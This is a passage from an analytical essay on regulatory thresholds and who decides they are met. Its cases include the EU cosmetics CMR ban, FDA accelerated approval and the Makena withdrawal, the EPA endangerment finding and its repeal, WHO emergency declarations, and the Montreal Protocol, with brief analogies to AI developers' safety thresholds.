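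A more recent ban concerned trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide (TPO), which makes gel nail polish harden under a lamp. EU law had allowed professionals to use it in nail products at up to 5 per cent. In January 2024 the Commission published TPO's classification as a category 1B substance toxic to reproduction. The classification and the ban both took effect on 1 September 2025, and salons had no extra time to use up their stocks.

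#### The attempt to loosen the rule

In July 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rule in a package to simplify chemicals law. Companies would get 12 months to stop supplying a banned product and 24 months to remove it from shops. The proposal would also exempt substances classified only for their effects when swallowed or inhaled, the Commission reasoning that people put cosmetics on their skin. National governments were reluctant, and in April 2026 a committee of the European Parliament sided with them, according to National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026).

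The full Parliament adopted its position later that month. In *Pandering to chemical industry risks public health time bomb*, the Greens/EFA group welcomed the return of a total ban on CMR substances but called the vote a step back. Negotiators reached a deal in June. The European Parliament's press release *Chemicals* confirms that they rejected the exemption for swallowing and inhaling, and that the new deadlines are shorter than the Commission wanted but longer than the existing ones. The table compares these deadlines with Parliament's earlier position, set out in the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)* (2026). Each pair of figures gives the months until a company must stop supplying a product and the months until it must be off the shelves.

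| Situation | Parliament's position, April 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requested an exemption | 6 and 15 | 6 and 12 |
| Exemption refused because the substance is unsafe | 3 and 12 | 3 and 9 |
| Exemption refused because an alternative exists | 24 and 48 | 24 and 36 |

The final text also changes the exceptions, as Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows. Companies must request an exemption within three months of the classification entering into force. The text drops the food safety condition, because new cosmetic ingredients may have nothing to do with food. An alternative now blocks an exemption only if it is safe, lowers the overall risk, works comparably well, is affordable to produce and is available in sufficient quantities. The ban does not apply to plant extracts, such as essential oils,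 that contain a CMR substance but are not classified as CMR as a whole. For these extracts, the Commission must ask the scientific committee for an opinion, normally due within 12 months, and amend the rules in light of it.

Matching the deadline to the reason for refusal makes sense. Under the new text, the makers of anti-dandruff shampoo would have had three years to replace an ingredient that the committee considered safe. But the text may reward companies for making hopeless requests. When a company asks to keep a substance in category 1A or 1B, the Commission may take up to 12 months longer to act, and the phase-out starts only once it has acted. A company refused on safety grounds has nine months to take its products off the shelves, compared with 12 if it had never asked. If the Commission uses all the extra time, the company gains nine months of sales of a product that the committee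 has found unsafe.

The presumption remains, but with wider exceptions and later deadlines. Even without a request, the last sale may now come 30 months after classification instead of 18, the Danish newspaper B.T. calculates in *EU indgår aftale om sundhedsskadelige stoffer i kosmetik* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). Ministers followed in November, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that publication was due before the end of the year, with entry into force 20 days later.

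### Medicines approved on early evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition before anyone has proved that it helps patients live longer or better. Under *accelerated approval*, the manufacturer shows that the drug has an effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the law permits the FDA to withdraw the approval but does not require it to.

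Makena, a hormone injection, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial in 463 women. About 37 per cent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted the lower rate of premature birth as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a larger trial to confirm that benefit.

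The results of that trial, in about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Births before 37 weeks were about as common with the drug (23 per cent) as with the placebo (22 per cent), and the babies were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer, by then called Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022 (Contemporary Pediatrics, *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena*). Both sides and members of the public gave presentations, and outside advisers voted. The presiding official then wrote a report, and both sides had until March 2023 to respond, according to the FDA.

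The advisers recommended withdrawal (Healio, 2023, *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval*). Covis announced in March that it would withdraw the drug itself. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist nonetheless issued a formal decision in April, which ended approval of Makena and eight generic applications on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023). That was two and a half years after the agency first proposed withdrawal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*) and about four years after the trial failed.

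An automatic rule would have excluded Covis's argument that the drug might have helped women at higher risk of premature birth even if it did nothing for the rest. Most of the women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and faced a much lower risk than those in the first, all of whom lived in the United States. The FDA looked for a benefit among the higher-risk women in the second trial and did not find one. It was right to check, because a single failed trial can mislead, but the check did not need to take four years. During that time, women continued to receive a drug that can cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, according to Fortune (2023).

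Fortune describes the decision as the first time the FDA had forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs once they knew the agency meant to act. (In 2011 the FDA had revoked approval for one use of the cancer drug Avastin against its maker's wishes, but the drug remained on sale for other uses.) Regulators with discretion therefore often negotiate with companies, and the process becomes slow when a company resists.

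#### How many approvals hold up

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval, manufacturers or the agency had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent). At least nine conversions therefore rested on weaker evidence, such as a longer period before the cancer grew.

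The two percentages measure different things. The FDA may reasonably accept slower tumour growth as a benefit in some cancers, and a trial can miss an improvement in survival if patients on the placebo later switch to the drug. But a regulator that can choose whether to act on a failed trial can usually also choose what counts as success. The study covers only cancer drugs, which account for most recent accelerated approvals, so it gives no confirmation rate for drugs like Makena.

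#### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress changed the procedure through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a manufacturer to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, so that the result arrives sooner. The agency must set the trial's conditions, such as target enrolment and completion date, by the time it approves the drug. Manufacturers must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation in its own right.

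The act also replaced the kind of hearing held for Makena. A manufacturer facing withdrawal is entitled to an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the manufacturer can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter. The FDA first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and ordered it less than eight months later, in February 2024. Comparing this with Makena somewhat overstates how much the reform sped up withdrawal, because Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and had less reason to fight.

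Congress still lets the FDA decide whether to withdraw approval after a failed trial, and the law sets no deadline for the agency to propose doing so.

### Delay, false alarms and political survival

Measured from the evidence to the effective date, the automatic link produced both the shortest delay and the longest:

| Product | Link | Starting point | Measure takes effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
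| Red No. 3 in cosmetics | Automatic, provisional permission | FDA's conclusion, February 1990 | February 1990 | None |
| Red No. 3 in food | Automatic, permanent permission | FDA's conclusion, February 1990 | January 2027 | 37 years |
| TPO in nail polish | Presumptive | Classification, January 2024 | September 2025 | 20 months |
| Makena | Discretionary | Failed trial, 2019 | April 2023 | About 4 years |

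These are single cases, and their starting points are not equivalent. The European figure leaves out the time officials spent on classification, which can take years. The two entries for Red No. 3 are the most informative because they involve the same agency, dye and evidence, but differ in what would happen if the FDA did nothing. An automatic link removes discretion over the response, but reluctant officials can still delay the step that triggers it. Drafters who want speed therefore need a deadline for that step, or a permission that expires unless renewed.

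It is easier to predict which rules will produce the most false alarms. The Delaney Clause produces the most because it doesn't let regulators consider whether a tumour in a rat matters for people. By the formula for setting thresholds, acting on very weak evidence of harm makes sense only if a miss would be vastly worse than a false alarm. That may be true of a red dye, which other colours can replace, but it was harder to argue for saccharin in 1977. The European rule lets manufacturers correct some false alarms at their own expense, though a small company may be unable to pay for the studies. AI developers have used a similar presumption when they activated safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can examine a doubtful result before it acts, but the delay harms patients if the result was right.

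An automatic link is easier to justify when the first response is mild, as in nuclear and bank supervision, than when the only response is a ban, as under the Delaney Clause.

Each kind of rule has survived politically for decades, but in a different way. The Delaney Clause still governs food additives and colours because Congress made exceptions when it threatened something that many people valued. Getting an exception depended on being able to mobilise Congress. Saccharin users got one within months and farmers within four years of the ruling against them, but Red No. 3 had too few defenders to get one. The European rule has its own procedure for exceptions, which may be why companies and the Commission tried to widen that procedure in 2025 instead of abolishing the ban. Accelerated approval has faced the opposite pressure. Its supporters value early access to drugs, so Congress responded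 to slow withdrawals by tightening the procedure and left the early approvals in place.

A regulator can also combine early access with a stricter default, under which approval expires unless it is renewed. The European Union grants some medicines conditional marketing authorisations on incomplete evidence, each valid for one year. To renew, the manufacturer has to apply and report on the studies it still owes. Regulators can still renew an authorisation after a disappointing trial, but they have to make that decision actively, and a manufacturer that wants to keep its drug on the market has no reason to delay it.

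## Who decides that the threshold has been met

When a finding automatically triggers a measure, opponents of the measure can't get far by arguing that it is too expensive, because the official who makes the finding isn't allowed to consider cost. They do better to argue that the danger hasn't reached the threshold, or to keep anyone from announcing that it has. Opponents gain more from controlling the finding when the law ties the measure to it more firmly.

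### How a finding can go wrong

Suppose the seaside town's hotel owners want to keep the beach open in August. If they pay for the laboratory, they can get favorable results without falsifying any by having it take samples at the end of the pier, where the current keeps the water clean. If the town pays, the owners can press for a sympathetic doctor on the panel that interprets the counts, or ask the mayor to replace the officer who signs. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they judge whether their own models have reached a threshold.

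The town must also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. The beach will stay open in such cases if the officer has to prove that the water is dangerous, but close if the hotels have to prove that it is safe. An officer who doesn't sign a report has in effect chosen whatever the rule prescribes when there is no finding. Whether anyone can challenge that failure to sign depends on who may sue. If hotels can sue the officer over a needless closure, but sick swimmers can't sue over a missed one, the officer will learn to avoid needless closures and tolerate missed ones.

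A finding may be disputed because the people whom the rule restrains, or others with a stake, control the evidence or the decision (*capture*), because elected leaders or their appointees block or reverse it to avoid its consequences (*political override*), or because experts honestly disagree about the evidence. These causes can look alike from outside. Asking whether the decision would have been the same if no measure had followed from it helps to distinguish them. Experts who honestly disagree would still do so, but a captured or overridden official would have had no reason to withhold the finding.

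### The endangerment finding

Section 202(a) of the US Clean Air Act requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new motor vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

The word "shall" requires EPA to set standards once the finding is made, although EPA still chooses how strict they are. "In his judgment" gives the decision to an official whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Congress adopted "reasonably be anticipated" in 1977, after a court case over leaded petrol, so that EPA could act on a risk before anyone had proved the harm.

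The section sets no numerical threshold and no deadline for making the finding. If the administrator makes no finding, there are no standards. IHMM, a body that certifies hazardous materials managers, notes that without the finding EPA has no authority under this section to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles. Anyone who can revoke the finding can therefore remove all the standards at once.

#### A ruling about silence

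In 1999 a group of private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because it might weaken the president's hand in persuading developing countries to cut their own emissions. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

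The majority held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons related to whether they were dangerous. It could find that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or explain that the science was too uncertain to judge either way, but it could not cite diplomatic concerns. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the duty to regulate arises only once the administrator makes a judgement, and that nothing in the Act limits the reasons for postponing one. The text gives Scalia some support, but his reading would let an administrator avoid the duty indefinitely by never making that judgement.

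The justices also split over who could bring the case. The majority let Massachusetts sue because rising seas were taking its coastline. Chief Justice John Roberts would have dismissed the case because he considered the harm too widespread and its connection to American cars too weak. If his view had prevailed, probably nobody could have challenged EPA's refusal in federal court.

#### The unopened email

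EPA staff drafted a finding that greenhouse gases endangered public welfare. On 5 December 2007 Jason Burnett, a senior EPA official, emailed it to the White House budget office, which reviews major rules. The New York Times reported in June 2008 that officials there knew what the message contained and did not open it. They asked Burnett to withdraw it, and he refused. In July 2008 EPA published a request for public comment instead of a finding.

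This was a political override, because Stephen Johnson, the administrator, agreed with the agency's staff. In January 2008 he told President Bush in a private letter, which a congressman released three years later, that the ruling and the latest science required EPA to propose a positive finding. White House officials could reasonably argue that Congress, which had passed an energy law in December 2007, was a better place to make climate policy. That is a serious objection to the measure, but under the Act it could not count against the finding. The Supreme Court had ruled out bad reasons for not deciding but had set no deadline, so officials could still delay by giving no reasons.

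#### The finding and its repeal

A new administrator, Lisa Jackson, signed the finding in December 2009. DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) summarises it as determining that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles contribute to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. EPA relied mainly on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council.

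Industry groups and several states sued, arguing that EPA had handed its judgement to outside bodies and had never said at what concentration the gases became dangerous. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected both arguments. It held that EPA needed no numerical threshold and could act on a small risk of great harm or a larger risk of lesser harm. The formula for setting thresholds involves the same trade-off, but here the administrator makes it case by case, and there is no published number to check the result against.

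President Trump ordered a review of the finding in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. EPA announced in March that it planned to repeal the finding and published a proposal in August, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). It completed the repeal on 12 February 2026. The repeal also removed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onward, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. The rule left in place fuel economy standards, limits on other pollutants, and limits on factories and power plants, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. EPA repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants in a separate rule in September.

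EPA's main argument is legal, and Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* describes a deliberate strategy of contesting the agency's authority instead of debating climate science. EPA now reads section 202 as giving it no power to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Opponents answer that the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2007. Supporters of the repeal reply that the Court was interpreting a general definition of "air pollutant", and that it has since become much less willing to infer broad powers from old laws. Their reply has some merit, but in 2007 the Court was also ruling on section 202 itself and told EPA how to apply it. The repeal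 will be hard to uphold unless the Supreme Court narrows or abandons that ruling.

The proposal also disputed the science. It drew on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers whom the Energy Department had recruited and who doubted mainstream assessments. They argued that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American policy would have too small an effect on the climate to detect. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that later research had strengthened it. Climate scientists do disagree about how much warming to expect and what it will cost, but a government can't show how common doubts are among them by choosing a panel of researchers who hold those doubts.

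EPA stopped relying on the report in the final rule and argued that vehicle standards would be "futile" because they would change the climate too little to matter. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion in which challengers object that this argument rests on data and methods EPA had never shown the public. The challengers add that a federal court found that the working group had broken transparency law. Menton, a blogger who favours the repeal, defends the researchers as leaders in their field and calls the motion a stalling tactic. A more serious problem with the futility argument is that the Act covers pollutants that "contribute" to a danger, and almost any single contributor to a global problem is too small to decide the outcome alone.

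The 2026 repeal was more open than the White House's conduct in 2007. EPA published a proposal, took comments and gave reasons that a court can test. The repeal still looks like political override, because the president ordered the review as part of a campaign against burdens on energy production, before EPA had gathered any new evidence. Calling it capture would require evidence that oil companies or carmakers controlled the decision, not just that they gained from it.

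Health and environmental groups filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, and dozens of other parties followed. The D.C. Circuit is hearing the cases together. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the court postponed the main briefs until it had ruled on preliminary motions. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the court had reached no final decision by early December.

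Menton worries that the case won't reach the Supreme Court before the president's term ends in January 2029. The timing matters because EPA argued that the Act does not cover climate change. If the Supreme Court agrees, only Congress can restore the standards. A later administrator could have reviewed the evidence and made the finding again if EPA had relied on science alone.

### Declaring a health emergency

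The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among governments. The criteria, none of which sets a numerical threshold, are that the event is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially requires a coordinated international response.

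Governments supply much of the evidence and must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an emergency. WHO's director-general decides whether it is one after consulting the affected country and an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee's advice is not binding. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen voting members opposed it.

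After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments and expire after three months unless extended. A declaration can also have severe informal consequences, because other countries may respond by closing their borders. An affected government therefore has reason to resist a declaration, and WHO depends on that government for information.

#### Ebola in 2014

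WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, former head of the charity Oxfam GB, could not explain why warnings from about May through July had brought no adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response (Update)* (2015). Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 suggest one reason. WHO officials worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

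Their fears were realistic. *Absorbing the Lessons of WHO's Ebola Response* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2015) reports that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans and other measures that went beyond its advice. In *Global health response to crises needs reform* (CMAJ, 2015), Stocking explains that such bans make countries afraid to declare outbreaks and keep out supplies and health workers. But the officials' fears had no bearing on whether Ebola met the criteria. The delay resembles political override, except that the officials seem to have anticipated the pressure and given way before it came.

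The same thing happened more openly in June 2019, when Ebola had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. The emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency, and its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from doing so and potentially a lot to lose. WHO declared the emergency a month later, after the committee's fourth meeting.

#### An extra level, at the top

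Critics of the 2014 delay also blamed the yes-or-no design. An official who can only declare a full emergency or do nothing will tend to wait for certainty. According to CMAJ, Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate alert, and Joanne Liu, then president of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, warned that without an earlier trigger "we're always going to wait for the catastrophe to happen". In January 2020 the committee split over whether to declare an emergency for the new coronavirus. Several members thought it was too early, given what the committee called the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. WHO declared one a week later. The members disagreed at least partly in good faith, since the evidence was changing daily, but the lack of a middle option made the dispute harder to settle.

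Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They added a level above the existing one, called a *pandemic emergency*. The text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). A communicable disease must meet four conditions, or for the first three be at high risk of meeting them:

- wide geographical spread to and within several countries;
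- more patients than those countries' health systems can handle;
- substantial social or economic disruption;
- a need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies.

A higher level may help mobilise vaccines and money in the worst cases, but it doesn't give WHO the earlier, milder alert that Stocking's panel wanted.

#### The declaration of May 2026

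On 15 May 2026 laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency. There were only ten confirmed cases, eight in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Uganda's capital, along with 246 suspected cases. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) justifies the declaration criterion by criterion. It treats uncertainty as a reason to act, because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

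The director-general declared the emergency before convening the committee, which no director-general had done before. The regulations seem to allow it. If the director-general and the affected country agree that there is an emergency, the director-general then seeks the committee's views on what to recommend. Earlier directors-general had waited for its opinion on whether there was an emergency largely by custom. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration.

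| Ebola outbreak | Announced or confirmed | Emergency declared | Delay | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Over 4 months | More than 28,600 |
| Eastern Congo | August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | Over 11 months | About 3,470 |
| Congo, Bundibugyo virus | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | More than 12,000 by 24 November 2026 |

The fastest declaration has not prevented a very large epidemic. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that about 5,900 people had died in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 24 November. The outbreaks differ too much for the table to show what speed achieves, since the 2018 epidemic had a vaccine and this one does not. But much of the delay in 2026 came before the director-general had a finding to act on. *Regional signals preceding the 2026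 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of illness resembling viral haemorrhagic fever that a surveillance programme detected in the region in March and April, though some may not have belonged to this outbreak. GeneXpert, a widely used testing platform, also can't detect the Bundibugyo species.

Governments also remained free to ignore the recommendations. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), WHO advised against entry bans, yet within days the United States barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of those countries. The regulations let countries go further than WHO advises if they can justify it on scientific grounds. *A Lesson Not Learned* argues that blanket bans do not meet that condition and discourage countries from reporting the next outbreak.

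The outbreak has also tested the new top level, the pandemic emergency. In August the committee expressed "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth, but Tedros followed its advice that this was still not a pandemic emergency, as WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records. That decision is defensible on the wording, because Uganda had detected no new cases since mid-July and the disease was therefore not spreading widely within several countries. The condition about geographical spread can keep a very deadly epidemic in one country below the threshold. In November Tedros again followed the committee's advice and kept the original emergency in force.

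### Controlling the evidence

An official who signs a finding in good faith can still be wrong if someone else chose the evidence or the people who interpret it. To guard against this in setting American air quality standards, the seven outside experts on the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee check EPA's summary of the research before policy officials consider whether to change a standard, as McCray and colleagues describe. However, the committee's members have no secure tenure.

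#### Three dismissals

In October 2018, EPA's acting head, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a panel of about twenty specialists who were helping the committee review the standard for fine particles, a pollutant that contributes to heart and lung disease. By then the committee had a new chair, Tony Cox, a risk analyst who had done work for the oil industry. Cox doubted that the usual studies, which compare death rates in more and less polluted places, could prove that particles caused the deaths. Most of the committee advised keeping the standard, and EPA kept it in 2020. The disbanded specialists met on their own and recommended a stricter one.

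President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021 and appointed a new one. Most of the new members favoured a stricter standard, and EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed that committee in January 2025.

Cox's objection is part of a real dispute about how to infer causes from observational data, and a committee benefits from a member who presses it. Wheeler's removal of the specialists is harder to defend, because it left the committee with less expertise to settle the dispute. EPA's own staff had also concluded that the evidence called the existing standard into question. Regan argued that a fresh start would restore trust in the committee after these irregularities. The fresh start may have been right about the science, but it confirmed that a new administration can replace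 the people who interpret the evidence, as both parties have now done. Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for misconduct, would make it harder for each election to change how the committee reads the evidence, though they would also have kept Cox in place for longer.

#### Glyphosate

Regulatory capture can also occur when assessors copy text from a manufacturer's application. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, was unlikely to cause cancer in people. It based this conclusion on a report by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In 2019 the plagiarism expert Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group, compared that report with the manufacturers' application. They classed about half of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism. The copied passages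 included the industry's judgements of which independent studies were reliable.

The German institute replied that assessors routinely adopt passages they have checked and agree with. Copying does not make its conclusion false, and regulators elsewhere reached the same conclusion. WHO's cancer research agency had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in March 2015, but it assessed whether the substance could cause cancer at all, not how likely it was to do so at the doses people receive. Part of the conflict therefore came from honest disagreement or from answering different questions. But readers of the German report could not tell which judgements the regulator had made and which it had taken from the companies.

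Some of the published research had a similar origin. In late 2025 a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found no health risk to people from glyphosate. Emails released in lawsuits had indicated that employees of Monsanto, the main manufacturer, had helped write the review without appearing as authors.

The burden of proof contributed to this problem. European law requires a manufacturer to show that its pesticide is safe, so the manufacturer commissions and pays for most of the studies. Putting the burden on industry therefore gives it control over much of the evidence, unless regulators can check it. Since 2021 companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to leave out those with unwelcome results.

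## Revising the rule as knowledge changes

Making a rule hard to change ties officials to old science, but if the rule is easy to change, it may last only until it costs somebody money. Suppose doctors in the seaside town discover that swimmers fall ill at 200 bacteria per 100 millilitres, but the rule still closes the beach only at 500. If the council can't change the rule, the health officer has to leave the beach open on days when the water makes people sick. But if a bare majority can change it at any meeting, the hotels will ask the council to raise the limit to 800 the first time the beach closes in a hot week.

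Drafters do better to make the difficulty of changing the rule depend on the direction of the change, its timing and the reasons for it. Making every change moderately difficult doesn't solve this problem, because it obstructs the doctors as much as the hotels.

### Devices that force change or slow it

Without a scheduled review, people tend to revise a rule only after a disaster, and then only the part that failed. Oye gives the example of NASA, which fixed the space shuttle's faulty seal after the Challenger accident in 1986 but ignored advice from the National Academy of Sciences in 1988 to set up continuing tests that would reveal other weaknesses. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. With a scheduled review, officials have to look at the evidence, but they may still not act on it.

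An *expiry date* is stronger, because something changes even if officials do nothing. Whether the change protects people depends on what expires. It did when permission to use the dye Red No. 3 in cosmetics lapsed. But if the town's closure rule expired every three years, the hotels could end it just by blocking its renewal.

Under a *one-way ratchet*, officials may tighten a rule but not loosen it. The US Clean Air Act contains a partial ratchet. If EPA relaxes a health standard, places that had not yet met the old one must keep controls at least as strict as before. However, a ratchet makes false alarms permanent. Under a full ratchet, Americans would still be without saccharin. Companies' resistance to a ratchet may also force drafters to start with a weaker threshold.

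A *supermajority* requirement slows both tightening and loosening unless it applies only to loosening. A *notice period* leaves opportunists with much less to gain. If a higher bacteria limit can't take effect until the following May, hotel owners have little to gain by demanding it in August. A *duty to publish reasons* lets courts and critics test the reasons for a change, though it doesn't block any change itself.

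The town could combine these devices. The council could tighten the limit at any meeting on the health officer's advice, but loosen it only by a two-thirds vote, with written reasons that cite new evidence, and only from the next season. The town could still correct a false alarm, but only after one more summer of needless closures.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These chemicals drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. When governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had known about the Antarctic ozone hole for two years but had not yet settled its cause. The negotiators compromised on halving the production and consumption of five CFCs by the late 1990s, and wrote into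 the treaty a way to change that target.

McCray and colleagues list the Montreal Protocol among several treaties that specifically provide for planned adaptation. At least every four years, the parties must reassess the controls using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes and their costs. The third panel includes engineers from industries that use the chemicals. They know which substitutes work, but some of their employers have an interest in what the panel concludes.

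The parties can then tighten controls on substances already listed in the treaty through a procedure called *adjustment*:

1. A government proposes the change, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before the parties meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. It now has to include majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries.
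3. Six months after formal notification, the change binds every party, including any that opposed it.

An ordinary treaty amendment, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Adding a new substance to the protocol still requires an amendment. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties used both procedures. The stricter dates for the original CFCs bound all parties by March 1991. The amendment, which added other chemicals, took effect in August 1992 for the countries that had ratified it.

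The table shows how the schedule for the five original CFCs changed in industrialised countries. The percentages are cuts from 1986 levels.

| Meeting | Intermediate steps | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989; 20% from mid-1993 | 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995; 85% from 1997 | 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 100% from 1996, except for essential uses |

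Within five years, a plan to halve these chemicals became a plan to eliminate them, with a deadline two and a half years earlier than the original. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund created in 1990 helped pay their costs.

New evidence came before each step. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere, and attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine from human sources. The treaty's panels reported in 1989 that atmospheric chlorine would keep rising even if every country met the 1987 targets. By 1991 scientists had found ozone losses at middle latitudes in spring and summer too, when more people are outdoors.

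#### Why tightening was possible

The adjustment procedure made it easy to act on this evidence, but governments also had to be willing. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988, days after the NASA-led panel reported, that it would stop making them. DuPont was developing substitutes, and a phase-out would guarantee a market for them. Users also found alternatives. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based processes or solder them in ways that needed no cleaning.

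The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed outside the treaty therefore could not expect to profit by supplying its members.

Oye points to a similar effect in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits. When the government cut the total, companies that had saved permits gained because their permits became more valuable. Drafters can't count on such allies, but they can sometimes create them, for instance by rewarding companies that prepare early.

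The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, suggests how much these conditions mattered. It fell under the same treaty, and the parties could adjust its schedule in the same way. But strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good substitute for some uses, and governments kept granting them exemptions for more than a decade after the 2005 phase-out date for industrialised countries.

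#### Unexpected emissions of CFC-11

In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions of the chemical, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, although reported production was close to zero. A campaign group's investigators then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

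The rule already prohibited this production, so the parties did not need to tighten it. At their meeting in late 2018 they asked the expert panels to investigate the sources and urged governments to enforce the ban. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase, according to studies published in 2021.

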